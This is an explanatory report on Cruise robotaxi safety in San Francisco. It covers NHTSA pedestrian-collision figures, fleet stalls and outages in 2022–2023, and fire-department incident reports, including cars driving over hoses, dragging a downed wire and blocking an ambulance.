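| Reports that Cruise identified as involving a conflict with a pedestrian | 1,113 |
| Collisions between a Cruise car and a pedestrian | 5 |
| Pedestrian collisions that caused injury | 3 |

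NHTSA's November letter had defined a conflict very broadly, to include any actual contact, any case where someone swerved or braked to avoid contact, and any near miss that either side perceived. A pedestrian who stepped out carelessly in front of a Cruise car could create a conflict even if the car responded perfectly. The 1,113 reports therefore show that such encounters were common, but not how often the car was at fault. Cruise also sorted the reports itself, and NHTSA's closing summary does not explain how.

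The count of five collisions is firmer, though NHTSA does not identify them all. They include the dragging and, presumably, the August collision, which would leave one other that caused an injury and two in which nobody was hurt. NHTSA had asked about cars with safety drivers as well as driverless ones, so some of these collisions may have happened during supervised testing.

NHTSA added that the Cruise car "took avoiding action" in all five cases but could not avoid the collision. That is a low standard, since even slowing by half a mile an hour, as the car did before the impact on 2 October, meets it. NHTSA's description also doesn't show whether a more careful car would have been going more slowly or braked sooner.

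NHTSA opened the investigation to learn whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians, but the recall it cited when closing the case addressed only what a car did after hitting someone.

### Was October Cruise's first pedestrian injury?

The August collision sent someone to hospital five weeks before the crash on 2 October. By these figures, the woman hurt in October was not the first pedestrian a Cruise car had injured in more than five million miles.

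Cruise worded its response to the investigation more carefully, telling Laing and Welch that its "safety record over 5 million miles continues to outperform comparable human drivers". Because this is a comparison with human drivers, it could be true even if Cruise's cars had hurt several pedestrians.

A claim of a first injury could be true only under a narrower definition. Counting only driverless cars might exclude one of the three injuries, if it happened with a safety driver aboard. It would probably not exclude the August collision, because California's list of collisions by cars on testing permits has no Cruise entry for that date, which suggests that the car was in regular driverless service. Counting only serious injuries would exclude knee pain from an impact at 1.4 mph, but the claim would then need to be worded as a first serious injury.

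Dates do not explain the difference either, because the August collision happened while Cruise was accumulating its five million miles. The four people hurt in the incidents covered by the hard-braking investigation were probably riders, not pedestrians, since the recall report describes vehicles and cyclists approaching from behind.

### Did a Cruise car move after an earlier collision?

Some of Cruise's cars probably moved after earlier collisions, since Cruise designed them to pull over after many kinds of crash. A car that lost a wing mirror to a passing van, for example, might properly have driven to the kerb. An earlier collision would matter as a warning if the car moved when it should have stayed still, especially with somebody close to it or underneath.

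The published accounts of the earlier collisions contain no confirmed case of a Cruise car moving after impact. However, they would probably not have mentioned a short movement if there had been one. Cruise's recall reports on the left-turn and bus crashes end at the moment of impact, as does Laing and Welch's account of the August collision with a pedestrian. NHTSA's summary of the ten hard-braking crashes does not describe the sequence of events in any of them, although in four of them an injured person must have been close to a Cruise car just after the impact.

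One collision report that Cruise filed with California describes a person on the ground in front of a car, but a human was driving. A test car on Hayes Street in San Francisco had stopped for a pedestrian who ran in front of it and then approached, yelling. The operator switched off the automated system and tried to drive away. The pedestrian then jumped onto the bonnet, fell in front of the car and stayed there for a time before fleeing. Because the automated system was already off, the incident is not evidence of how it responded after a collision.

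The individual crash narratives would be the best place to look for other cases. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Reports* lists about 80 reports from Cruise for the two years before the dragging. It has entries for the dates of the left-turn and bus crashes, so the state probably holds a fuller description of both. But it has no Cruise entry for 26 August or 2 October 2023, the dates of the two pedestrian injuries that prompted the federal investigation. California legislators later cited this gap in *CA AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–2024 session.

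In *Are self-driving cars already safer than human drivers?* (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee used dozens of crash reports from Cruise and its rival Waymo to compare their cars with human drivers. He had read every report the two companies filed in California that year, along with their earlier reports on driverless cars, and counted 102 driverless crashes, according to a passage quoted in *Driverless Cars May Already Be Safer Than Human Drivers* (2023). His search was close to the one needed here, but he published a month before the dragging, when he had no particular reason to note whether a car had moved after a collision. No one appears to have published a count of such movements since.

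The federal narratives cover more of Cruise's driving, but a search of them could not rule out that a Cruise car had moved after an earlier collision. NHTSA warns that a company's first report may be incomplete. The company must file an update if it receives new information, but it doesn't have to look for any. Cruise left the dragging out of its first narrative of the October crash, even though NHTSA later recorded that the company had given the agency video of the dragging before filing.

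In a November letter, NHTSA asked Cruise for the monthly number of "collision response incidents" from June 2021 to October 2023, with and without a safety driver. It defined these as incidents in which the software lost track of or misidentified something around the time of a collision, and then responded inappropriately. This definition closely fits the dragging, but it would also cover a car that misjudged an impact with a traffic cone. The agency also asked whether Cruise's requirements and tests had covered a person trapped beneath a car before October, or whether the company had added this afterwards.

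The answers could settle whether the software had failed in this way before, but NHTSA's closing summary does not give them. The summary lists 34 crash entries and 9 injuries in the material from Cruise, while NHTSA counted 5 collisions and 3 injuries as involving pedestrians. Some of the difference may come from duplicate reports of the same crash. The rest could be collisions with cars, bicycles or objects that Cruise included because they were relevant to how the software behaved after a crash. NHTSA does not say what happened in those collisions, or whether any of the cars drove on.

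The November recall report from Cruise (2023) identified no earlier case, and the company could search data that no outsider had. This is the best available evidence that no Cruise car had dragged anyone before, since the company would have had great difficulty leaving such an injury out of a safety recall. It is weaker evidence about cases in which a car misread an impact and pulled over without hurting anyone. Cruise did not say how many of those it had found, or whether it had counted them.

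## Why did Cruise cars stall and block streets in groups?

Cruise designed its cars to stop when they could not safely continue. A car that stopped in a lane obstructed other traffic, and several stopping at the same corner could block the street.

### How a car came to a halt

A car could stall because it had a fault, lost its connection to Cruise or met a scene its software could not interpret. The more serious faults put a car into a degraded state in which it had to park, but others were mundane. At a hearing on 7 August 2023, recorded in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023), Cruise said that problems with tablets, windows and doors had left some cars stuck.

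When the software could not find a way through a scene, it contacted a remote assistance adviser to confirm which path to take. If that did not work, Cruise had to send someone to the car. Advisers also ordered some stops, and Cruise admitted that they sometimes did so too early out of excessive caution.

Cruise designed its cars to seek a minimal risk condition, such as a stop, if they lost service from its internal systems, and said that state rules required this. WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) explained that California made companies certify that a driverless car had a two-way link with an employee overseeing it. The computers that drive the car are on board, but without a connection nobody could help it out of a difficulty or speak to its passengers.

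Human drivers also stop in bad places, but they usually move again within seconds. On 30 September 2022, a Cruise car nearly collided with a light rail train carrying 140 riders at Carl and Cole streets, then blocked the tracks in both directions for about seven minutes. SFMTA argued in its *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023) that a human driver who made the same mistake would probably have backed up and let the train pass.

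### Why one cause could stop many cars

Cruise's cars could stall in groups, as cars with human drivers rarely do, because they shared servers, mobile networks, remote staff and software. A failed server could stop cars anywhere in the city, while an overloaded mobile network would affect only the cars in its area. A weakness in the software could stop each car that met the same kind of scene, though it would not stop every car at the same moment. In *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution*, Tumlin, Chang and Hillis (2023) similarly argued that because Cruise's cars generally ran the same driving system, a driving mistake by one could be treated as a mistake the whole fleet would have made.

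Remote staff can become a bottleneck even when every car and connection is working. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of intersections (Fortune, 2025). Waymo had programmed its cars to request confirmation from a person at such lights. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, according to the company's account in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Cruise's cars similarly depended on remote staff, since they contacted remote assistance every time they detected an emergency vehicle.

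When one Cruise car stopped, others could get stuck behind it. Around midnight on 21 June 2022, a man walking through the Tenderloin saw one stopped in a crosswalk and returned a few minutes later to find two more behind it. A fourth then arrived and started to steer around them, so a stopped car did not always trap the next one.

Shared routes probably made it more likely that Cruise cars would stall in groups. People who had ridden in or watched the cars told WIRED that the cars tended to avoid the busiest streets, which would have concentrated them on the remaining streets. In May 2022, a driver got stuck behind four stopped Cruise cars at an intersection near Golden Gate Park, and another group blocked the same intersection weeks later.

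### The outages of May and June 2022

On the evening of 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. According to internal documents that WIRED saw, the cars sat stopped in the street. Staff could not tell where the cars were, talk to the riders or use the system for guiding stopped cars to the roadside. A Cruise spokesperson replied that the cars "were able to move over" using their fallback systems. Both accounts could be partly true if some cars stopped first and pulled over later, but neither gives the number of cars that left the traffic lane. Cruise's reply suggests that it already judged a fallback by whether the car pulled over.

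That month an anonymous Cruise employee wrote to the CPUC that the company lost contact with its driverless cars "with regularity" and sometimes could recover them only by tow truck. On 2 June the CPUC gave Cruise permission to charge for rides. The commission did not say whether it had considered the letter.

A larger blockage followed on 28 June. Over 90 minutes, nearly 60 cars across the city lost contact with a Cruise server and stopped working, according to internal messages seen by WIRED. Cruise's later recall over left turns covered 80 systems that had run its software that spring. If those 80 were the whole driverless fleet, the outage disabled about three-quarters of it.

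The biggest group formed at Gough and Fulton streets. A bouncer at a nearby bar said that from about 10 p.m. Cruise cars came down Gough, turned right onto Fulton and stopped. He said there were more than 20, while the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022) reported "as many as 20". At one point the cars blocked two of Gough's three southbound lanes. The first Cruise employee arrived after about 20 minutes, and staff began moving the cars by hand. They finished after midnight, and their own double-parked cars added to the obstruction.

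S&P Global's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours* adds that remote assistance recovered some of the cars, so Cruise must have regained contact with part of the fleet while staff were still clearing the rest. Restoring a connection did not immediately clear the street, which may explain why the internal messages refer to 90 minutes and the bouncer to about two hours.

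Cruise cars also blocked traffic away from Gough and Fulton. Around midnight, near Golden Gate Park, a driver pulled up behind two Cruise cars that did not move when the light turned green. More Cruise cars stopped behind him, trapping him, another driver and a paratransit bus. He escaped by driving over the median kerb, and estimated that the blockage lasted at least 15 minutes. At about 12.30 a.m. someone else reported four Cruise cars blocking traffic near Fell and Masonic.

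Cruise publicly said only that "an issue" had caused some cars to "cluster together", that it had resolved the problem and that no passengers were affected. The evidence for a server failure therefore comes from the internal messages. They are good evidence that cars lost contact, but they don't show why the server failed or why so many cars ended up at one corner.

Other clusters have no published cause. At 9.07 p.m. on 23 September 2022, five Cruise cars were standing on Mission Street near 29th Street, two in the southbound bus lane, two in the lane beside it and one across the double yellow line, facing oncoming traffic. A bus could often get around a single stalled car, but this group left no gap. SFMTA calculated that the blockage delayed one bus for at least 13 minutes and directly affected 45 riders, and that it would have affected about 100 in the daytime.

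### North Beach, 11 August 2023

The North Beach stall happened on a Friday night, one day after the CPUC approved paid driverless rides at all hours. California Today's *A bumpy ride for San Francisco's driverless taxis* (2023) reported that ten Cruise cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing and blocked traffic for 15 minutes. The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported nearly a dozen cars on Vallejo Street, among the district's bars and restaurants.

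Cruise said the likely cause was that crowds leaving the Outside Lands music festival had disrupted the mobile networks its cars relied on. Critics objected that the festival was several miles away, according to New Mobility News' *Cruise agrees to reduce fleet of robotaxis after series of bizarre incidents* (2023). The distance does not rule out Cruise's explanation, because some festivalgoers may have gone on to North Beach, where the cars stalled, and used their phones there.

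If Cruise was right, the problem was harder to fix than a failed server, because Cruise could repair or duplicate its own equipment but did not run the mobile networks. Big public events also increase both taxi demand and the load on those networks.

### How often cars stalled

No public count covers every stall. The available figures come from the city and the companies, which counted different things over different periods.

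| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 29 May to 31 December 2022 | Reported unplanned stops in traffic lanes, mostly by Cruise cars | 92 |
| City | June to December 2022 | Reports of any kind about driverless Cruise cars | 101 |
| City | January to April 2023 | Reports of any kind about driverless Cruise cars | 154 |
| Cruise | 1 January to 18 July 2023 | Driverless cars that got stuck unexpectedly and needed field staff | 177 |
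| Waymo | 1 January to 30 June 2023 | Stops in unexpected places during public rides, ended by people on the scene | 58 |

The 92 stops best match the usual meaning of a stall. SFMTA included cars that reached a minimal risk condition in a traffic lane and cars that staff had to retrieve from a lane, but excluded cars parked at the kerb or on private property. About 14 of the stops (15 per cent) involved more than one Cruise car. The stops lasted from minutes to hours.

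City officials learned of these stops largely from 911 calls, and assumed they heard about only some. Most happened at night, when fewer people were around to notice. Location may also have affected which stops people reported, since 88 per cent of the stops were on streets with public transport, where a blocked lane inconveniences many people at once.

By August 2023, the city had received almost 600 reports about Cruise and Waymo combined since driverless service began, according to *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023). This total is less useful for measuring stalls because it also includes erratic driving and illegal manoeuvres.

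The count of 177 retrievals comes from Cruise's own records, so it did not depend on bystanders reporting them. That is nearly one a day, or one for about every 11,500 driverless miles in San Francisco. A passenger was aboard in 26 cases. Cruise appears to have said that cases took an average of 14 minutes to resolve, though the hearing transcript is garbled at that point. In about a quarter of cases, staff dealt with something around the car, such as debris, without touching the car. In 37 per cent they had to do something to the car, and in 34 per cent they took it back to a Cruise facility. About one per cent of cases needed a tow.

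Waymo reported an average of about 10 minutes, but its 58 cases are not comparable with Cruise's 177 because Waymo counted only stops during public rides. The closest Cruise figure is the 26 retrievals with a passenger aboard, though Cruise also defined a stop differently.

Cruise also gave the California Public Utilities Commission a breakdown of causes.

| Cause given by Cruise | Share of the 177 retrievals |
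|---|---|
| Product issues, such as tablets, windows and doors | 54% |
| Members of the public interfering with or damaging the car | 22% |
| Remote assistance stopping the car too early | 17% |
| Loss of service from Cruise's internal systems | 7% |

The list has no separate category for scenes the software could not interpret. Cruise may have filed such cases under product issues, which would make that label misleading, or remote assistance staff may have resolved most of them without sending anyone. Lost service accounted for seven per cent of the cases, about 12, but that figure is weak evidence about group stalls because the count began after the 2022 outages and ended 24 days before the North Beach stall.

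Cruise's definition left out some incidents that had alarmed the city. Friedlander, of SFMTA, told the hearing that officials had recently reviewed a handful of cases with the companies. The companies had classed none of them as a retrieval or a minimal risk condition. The 177 would not include a car that held up a bus and then drove off by itself.

The city and Cruise also disagreed about the trend. Cruise said its retrieval rate had improved to one per 30,000 miles in June 2023. Friedlander said the city received more incident reports that month than in any other. Both could be right, because Cruise measured retrievals per mile, while the city counted reports of every kind about both companies. A fleet that stalls less often per mile can still block more streets if it drives many more miles.

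SFMTA had proposed a better measure of this, the total lane-minutes of obstruction relative to miles driven. Two lanes blocked for an hour would count as 120 lane-minutes, whether one car was responsible or ten. The measure would have distinguished a brief stop on a side street from an evening blockage like the one at Gough and Fulton.

The California Public Utilities Commission agreed in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved Cruise's expansion, that unplanned stops could be hazardous. But it called the city's evidence "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its decision. The city could hardly meet that standard, because the commission did not yet require companies to report such stops in detail.

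### The federal investigation of immobilised cars

NHTSA's hard-braking investigation, PE22-014, also covered incidents in which Cruise cars became immobilised. NHTSA had learned of these incidents from discussions with Cruise, from the press and from San Francisco's transport agencies. It did not know how many there had been, and set out to establish how often they happened, how long they lasted and what harm they did.

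NHTSA treated hard braking and immobilisation as distinct problems that both turned a Cruise car into an unexpected obstacle. A stalled car could leave passengers to get out in a traffic lane, force other drivers into oncoming traffic or a bicycle lane, or delay an emergency vehicle.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 20 August 2024, after gathering information from Cruise and five other operators. It had opened the case partly to find out how many immobilisations there had been and how long they lasted, but it published no figures on either. It concluded that the risk depended heavily on where a car stopped and how visible it was, and noted that the hazard lights came on automatically. None of the immobilisations it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury.

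San Francisco had reported a stall that led to a crash. In a filing to the CPUC, Tumlin and colleagues wrote that two privately owned cars collided near Shrader and Oak streets on 10 March 2023 while trying to pass a disabled driverless Cruise car. NHTSA may never have reviewed that filing. Federal crash reports could also have missed the crash if the stalled car's automated system had been off for more than 30 seconds before the collision.

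Recall 24E-067, which ended the case, dealt only with unexpected braking. NHTSA did not require a recall for stalling.

### What Cruise changed

Cruise told the California Public Utilities Commission that it was improving its remote advisers' training and decision trees so that the advisers would order fewer unnecessary stops. It attributed the fall in retrievals during 2023 to more reliable cars. Cruise described no comparable remedy for lost service, saying only that such cases were infrequent and that the cars responded as state rules required.

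A year earlier Cruise had told WIRED that it was working to make stops less frequent, but that they would remain part of its "overall safety operations". That was a reasonable answer for a single faulty car, which has to stop somewhere, but a weaker one for the outages, in which cars that could still drive stopped because something elsewhere had failed. Whatever Cruise did to its servers after June 2022, a poor mobile connection could still stop a group of its cars 13 months later, by the company's own account.

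Cruise was also slow to discuss the effects on public transport. It met city staff about incidents involving police and fire crews, but SFMTA said the company had declined to discuss the blocked buses and trains in detail. Shortly before the August 2023 hearing, Cruise and Waymo reviewed some incidents with the city, and both attributed some of the trouble to mistakes by their remote advisers, according to Nicholson and colleagues. Friedlander called the meetings very positive and said she wished they had started much earlier.

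## What went wrong at fire and emergency scenes?

The fullest account of how Cruise's cars behaved around emergency crews comes from the *Unusual Occurrence* reports written by San Francisco Fire Department crews, and the renamed forms that replaced them. These run from April 2022 to 22 August 2023 and describe 68 incidents, excluding duplicates. Of these, 46 involved Cruise cars, 21 involved Waymo cars, and one involved a car whose company the crew did not name. Mission Local published another Cruise case, from Hayes Street in January 2023, that is missing from this set.

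Other totals are harder to use because they combine the two companies. The city counted nearly 60 written reports in its 16 August filing, *San Francisco's Motion to Stay Resolution Approving Authorization* (SFMTA, SFCTA and San Francisco Planning Department, 2023). Strong Towns' *San Francisco's "Robo-Taxis" Are Causing More Than Headaches* put the figure at more than 70 since May 2022.

The Cruise incidents fall into four groups, according to the main problem each crew described.

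| Main problem | Cruise incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driving into, or stopping close to, a place where crews were working | 23 | On 6 May 2023 a car sat behind a fire vehicle for 20 minutes, then pulled out and narrowly missed a firefighter |
| Stopping in the way of crews going to or from a call | 13 | On 5 April 2022 a car stopped beside a refuse truck and left no gap for an engine on its way to a fire |
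| Moving too close to a fire vehicle on the move, or to the crew guiding it | 6 | On 13 July 2023 a car sped past a truck that was about to reverse into its station, and just missed a spotter |
| Driving over or onto a hose | 4 | On 9 May 2023 a car ran over several lengths of hose outside a station |

We can't calculate an incident rate from these numbers, because crews had no reason to record encounters that went smoothly. San Francisco has the ninth busiest fire department in the country, and one of its engines answers about 9,100 calls a year, according to Nicholson and colleagues. Cruise's cars must therefore have passed a great many emergency vehicles without trouble. The reports also don't show that Cruise's cars were worse than Waymo's, because they don't record how much each company drove near fire crews.

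It is also unclear whether incidents were becoming more frequent, because the department was pressing crews to report more of them. Fifteen of the 46 Cruise incidents happened in the first three weeks of August 2023, compared with seven in all of July. In April, a senior officer had written that many incidents were going unreported and told battalion chiefs to make sure crews filed the forms. In August, another officer asked for a form on every incident.

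### Cars that stopped and stayed

Most of the problems involved cars that were stationary or barely moving. Cruise's cars often stopped near the flashing lights and stayed there, sometimes for as long as the emergency lasted, whereas a human driver who stops for a fire engine usually looks for a way to leave once it has passed or parked.

Some crews came to suspect that the lights on emergency vehicles were keeping Cruise cars from moving. On 21 August 2023, a Cruise car stopped in front of a fire station while a truck was trying to leave for an alarm. The crew switched off all the truck's lights, and the car eventually drove away. Two weeks earlier, on Cesar Chavez Street, a Cruise car tried to drive through a crash scene where firefighters were treating the injured. Police moved the squad car that was shielding the scene, and crews switched off their warning lights, to let the Cruise car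 reset and turn off. Switching off the lights did not always work. On 11 August, another truck turned off its lights behind a stopped Cruise car, but the car did not move, and the truck had to drive over construction cones to get past.

Delaying a fire crew by even a few seconds could matter a lot. Before dawn on 14 July 2023, Truck 5 reached an occupied apartment building on Post Street where fire was coming out of a top-floor window. A Cruise car stood in the middle of the road with its hazard lights flashing, blocking both places where the truck could have raised its ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then parked on the far side of the street, and the car drove on once the truck was out of its way.

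Firefighters also had trouble directing the cars. On Pine Street on 26 April, an officer waved and walked towards a Cruise car to get it to leave room for a ladder truck, but the car moved forward to about six feet behind an engine. The crew pounded on the windows until one rolled down and a remote worker apologised for the "inconvenience", but the car still did not move at once. On 9th Avenue in July, a car drove back and forth for about ten minutes, blocking a truck and an ambulance, while firefighters moved a patient and their equipment away from it.

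Cruise staff at the scene could not always help either. In June, a Cruise car boxed in a fire engine outside one of the company's car parks. The technicians there told the crew that someone from the main campus had to move the car, and nobody had come by the time the engine got out.

When asked about such incidents in spring 2023, Cruise told Mission Local that it was "constantly improving" its technology and had a "great relationship" with the fire department. Fire officials agreed that they had a good relationship with the company's representatives, but they did not share its view of the technology.

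### Hayes Street, January 2023

In the best-known case, firefighters broke a Cruise car's window while fighting a fire on the 1300 block of Hayes Street. According to a firefighter's report dated 22 January, the driverless car kept rolling towards them and their hoses. The firefighter shouted at it twice and banged on the bonnet, then smashed the window, "and the vehicle stopped". In a protest letter to the CPUC, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the city gave the date as 21 January and also wrote that crews could not stop the car until they had shattered a front window.

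Cruise gave a different account, saying that the car had already stopped after trying to pull over and had done what the company expected (Templeton, 2023, *San Francisco Fire Dept. Decided They Should Smash The Window*). The firefighter may have broken the glass just as the car was finishing a manoeuvre, so both accounts could be honest. But Cruise's version is not very reassuring, because if the car was pulling over to get out of the way, it may have moved closer to people and hoses.

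### Four cars and four hoses

If a car drives over an empty fire hose, the hose can wind into the wheel and axle and sweep firefighters off their feet, as the city explained in its August filing. A hose full of water can burst, which cuts off water to the fire. California law forbids driving over a hose that a fire department is using.

Cruise cars did so at least four times, according to the San Francisco Fire Department.

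On 12 June 2022, Engine 14 was supplying water to a working fire through large hoses laid across the street near Anza Street. A driverless car stopped in front of the hoses, then accelerated to 10 or 15 mph, drove over them and continued to the next traffic light. The crew and a police officer saw it. Nobody was hurt, and the hoses stayed intact.

On 24 January 2023, a crew was putting out a fire on the pavement at Laguna and Hayes streets when a Cruise car approached quickly and stopped on the hose, between the firefighters and their engine. The crew could not move the car. An officer spoke to a remote operator through its intercom, and moving the car took another five minutes.

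On 9 May 2023, a Cruise car drove over hoses laid out for a drill in front of Station 2 on Powell Street, along with metal fittings used to divide one hose line into several. It stopped when firefighters walked up to it. A fire official estimated the damage at several thousand dollars.

On 21 August 2023, the crew of Engine 42 was fighting a car fire on Silver Avenue, and other drivers were turning round to avoid it. A Cruise car came up very fast, ran over the hose and stopped short of the engine. While the crew was finishing up, the car set off again, turned a corner and stopped about 50 feet away, blocking that street until a Cruise technician arrived. The episode lasted about 45 minutes.

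None of the crews described a car catching or dragging a hose. The January car stopped on one and stayed there until a remote operator had spoken to the crew. The August car crossed the hose, stopped, and then drove off again, apparently without help from anyone at the scene. The officer did not record whether the hose was still under the car when it stopped, or whether someone at Cruise had directed it to move.

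Firefighters could see only what the cars did, so what the cars sensed has to be inferred. The June 2022 car stopped before the hoses. It may have detected them and classed them as safe to drive over, or it may have stopped for something else, such as the police officer directing traffic. Nothing the firefighters recorded suggests that any of the four cars registered the contact as a collision.

The city told the CPUC that companies did not have to report such incidents to state or federal regulators. The city was probably wrong about the May case, because NHTSA's definition of a crash included an impact that damaged property. It was right that the other three did not require federal crash reports, since crews found no damage or injury.

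### The wires on Clay Street, March 2023

On the night of 21 March 2023, a storm brought down trees and overhead wires that power San Francisco's trolleybuses. Firefighters from Engine 41 closed the block of Clay Street between Hyde and Leavenworth with caution tape and sandwich boards. The transit agency had already cut the power, but in places the wires lay on the ground or hung low across the road.

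Shortly before 10 p.m. the crew went to the top of the block and found two driverless Cruise cars in the intersection. The officer wrote that the cars had driven through the tape at Hyde Street, hit a wire and tangled it in the equipment on their roofs. They had then continued uphill through the second line of tape. The wire tightened as the street rose, and the cars stopped. Cruise employees took manual control and had to back them half a block downhill to release the tension. The officer's photographs showed tape and a sandwich board wrapped around one car.

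According to Slashdot's *Driverless Taxis are Causing More 'Disruptions', San Francisco Officials Complain*, a summary of a San Francisco Chronicle report, only one of the two cars caught the wire. The fire officer's wording is inconsistent on this point, but in both accounts a car pulled the wire up the rest of the block.

Cruise was vaguer in its public statement, telling ABC7 News that because of storm damage some of its cars had "briefly entered areas with downed trees or power lines". It said that some had driven out by themselves and that it had sent teams to remove others. In the part ABC7 quoted, Cruise did not mention that a car had kept driving with a wire caught on it.

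This is strong evidence that a Cruise car dragged something for a considerable distance six months before the October crash, but weaker evidence about why. The officer concluded that the car had not recognised hitting or dragging the wire, but the crew arrived after the cars had stopped and worked out the route from the broken tape, the wire and the cars' positions. Their reconstruction of the movement is convincing, because the cars could hardly have ended up there otherwise, but it can't show what the software had detected.

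The car should have stayed put or pulled over if it had registered a collision, but it carried on through a second line of tape. The simplest explanation is that the wire, and perhaps the sandwich board too, didn't jolt the car enough for the software to register a collision. If so, the failure came at an earlier step than in October, when the software registered an impact but got its location wrong.

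What stopped the cars is also uncertain. The officer's explanation was that the tightening wire held them back, which fits the fact that staff had to reverse the cars to free them. But a remote operator might have stopped the cars on Clay Street, or the software might have reacted to something in the intersection. If the wire did stop them, then physical resistance ended this incident, as it did the October dragging, and the cars could have dragged a lighter object much further.

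### The car that reported a collision

A less well-known incident may resemble the October sequence of events more closely. On 31 May 2023 an engine and a truck were parked on Vermont Street with their emergency lights on while crews prepared to put equipment away. A Cruise car named Carnation slowed about 15 feet behind the engine, then crept forward in stops and starts until it was about three feet away.

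An officer who thought the crew was in danger followed the department's instructions and moved a rectangular device mounted where a wing mirror would normally be. The car stopped for a moment, and all four of its screens showed the message "Carnation reported a collision". It then drove to within 18 inches of the engine's bumper, turned into the opposite lane and parked beside the engine. It sat there for a few minutes with its doors locked and the message still showing, and nobody spoke through the intercom. Then a map replaced the message and the car drove off.

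This is the only report in the San Francisco Fire Department file that describes a Cruise car indicating a collision and then moving. The message is good evidence that the software had registered a collision, although somebody had only moved part of the car by hand. The car's subsequent movement is also well documented, because the officer was standing next to the car.

It is less clear why the car moved. It may have been making the pull-over that Cruise programmed its cars to make after some collisions. A person standing next to the car had just touched its side, so the software might well have recorded a side impact, this time correctly. But the car parked in the lane for oncoming traffic, which is an odd place for a pull-over to end. It may instead have resumed its attempt to get round the engine, or a remote operator may have guided it without speaking to the crew.

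Under any of these explanations, the car moved off very soon after registering contact, with firefighters close by. It dragged nobody, and nothing suggests it had lost track of anyone. But Cruise would have had the logs, and an engineer investigating why the car had driven on after reporting a collision would have been examining the same part of the software that failed in October.

Two months later, on 28 July, firefighters at Station 5 put a traffic cone on the bonnet of a Cruise car that had come too close to their truck. A Cruise representative suggested removing the cone so that someone could move the car remotely. The officer refused to take that chance and left the cone in place until a person arrived to drive the car away.

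### Did two cars delay an ambulance?

The most serious accusation against Cruise before October concerned a pedestrian who died. At about 10.50 p.m. on 14 August 2023, an ambulance crew went to Seventh and Harrison streets, where a vehicle had hit the pedestrian. Harrison Street has four lanes there, all westbound. The pedestrian lay in the two left lanes, behind a fire engine and a police car. Two Cruise cars had stopped in the two right lanes.

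According to two reports filed by the ambulance crew, the police tried and failed to take manual control of the Cruise cars. The cars were still there when the crew had loaded the patient, so firefighters had to find an officer to move the police car and let the ambulance out. The patient was pronounced dead 20 to 30 minutes after arriving at hospital. Both reports state that the delay contributed to a "poor" outcome.

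Cruise denied that its cars had delayed the ambulance, saying that one had left promptly and that there had been room to pass the other. That contradicts the crew's account of two cars blocking both lanes while they loaded the patient.

Even if the crew was right about the lanes, its claim about the patient goes further than the reports support. Neither report gives the length of the delay. Two days after the incident, the department was still trying to find out how long the cars had stood there and how long they had held up the ambulance, according to a note added to the first report. The patient already had catastrophic injuries and was barely breathing when the crew arrived. A short delay could have mattered, but nobody can judge its effect without knowing how long it lasted. The reports are better evidence that the crew had to find another way out than that the cars caused the patient's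 death.

### The fire engine collision of 17 August 2023

Three days later a fire engine on its way to an emergency hit a Cruise car at Polk and Turk streets. The car had one passenger, whom paramedics treated at the scene and took away by ambulance with what Cruise believed were "non-severe injuries", according to Fortune (2023). In its first statement, Cruise said its car had entered the intersection on a green light and the emergency vehicle had struck it.

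Even with a green light, drivers in California must yield to an emergency vehicle approaching with its lights and siren on, a rule Nicholson and colleagues had reminded the CPUC of ten days earlier. Cruise later explained that buildings had limited the car's view down the side street, and that the engine was in the oncoming lane to get round other traffic. It said the car had detected the engine and braked, but too late to avoid the collision.

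Those conditions would have made the engine harder to see, but they are common for city fire crews. Firefighters often drive through red lights or on the wrong side of the road, and most corners have buildings on them.

Cruise also had a close warning of this danger. On the night of 11 June, Truck 3 was crossing Leavenworth Street against a red light at about 10 mph, with its lights and siren on. Drivers in the left and right lanes of the street had stopped before the intersection. A Cruise car in the centre lane did not slow down until it was in the intersection, and it stopped a few feet from the truck's rear wheels. In April the same truck's crew had reported another Cruise car lurching towards the truck's path at Polk and Geary streets while all other traffic stood still.

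The reports do not show whether the same software fault caused the two near misses and the collision. But the situations in June and August were very similar, and only feet separated the two outcomes. It is also unclear how much Cruise knew about the June incident, since the crew did not contact the company.

### What the city asked for

By August 2023 the city had fairly specific requests for Cruise and Waymo. Nicholson and colleagues asked for cars that were better at detecting caution tape, cones and wires, and for quicker ways to keep the cars out of emergency sites. They also objected that the companies' training for firefighters did not address the problems crews were having.

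San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) described some progress two months later in *San Francisco’s Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023). The city's emergency managers had begun to notify the companies electronically of active firefighting scenes and how far away to stay. Cruise and Waymo reported that they were improving their software. Firefighters still wanted the cars to stay farther away, leave scenes faster and let crews move them.

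The electronic notices could keep cars away from a fire once the city knew about it, but they could not help a car recognise a wire already caught on its roof. On 24 October, the day the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, SFCTA said it was too early to judge whether the changes would work.

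## What did critics warn about, and did their complaints push Cruise towards pulling over?

Before October 2023, Cruise's critics complained mainly that its cars stopped in the wrong places and got in the way of emergency crews. Most of them wanted the cars to clear the road faster. Their complaints may have pushed Cruise towards making its cars pull over, which the car was trying to do when it dragged the pedestrian.

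### What the critics predicted

According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agencies commented on Cruise's first application for regular driverless service in November 2021 and protested against the company's expansion on 25 January 2023. They argued in the protest that unplanned stops could push other drivers into unsafe manoeuvres and cause collisions. By the city's account, this happened less than seven weeks later, when two private cars collided while trying to pass a disabled Cruise car. The agencies had also told NHTSA about stalled cars before it opened its investigation in December 2022.

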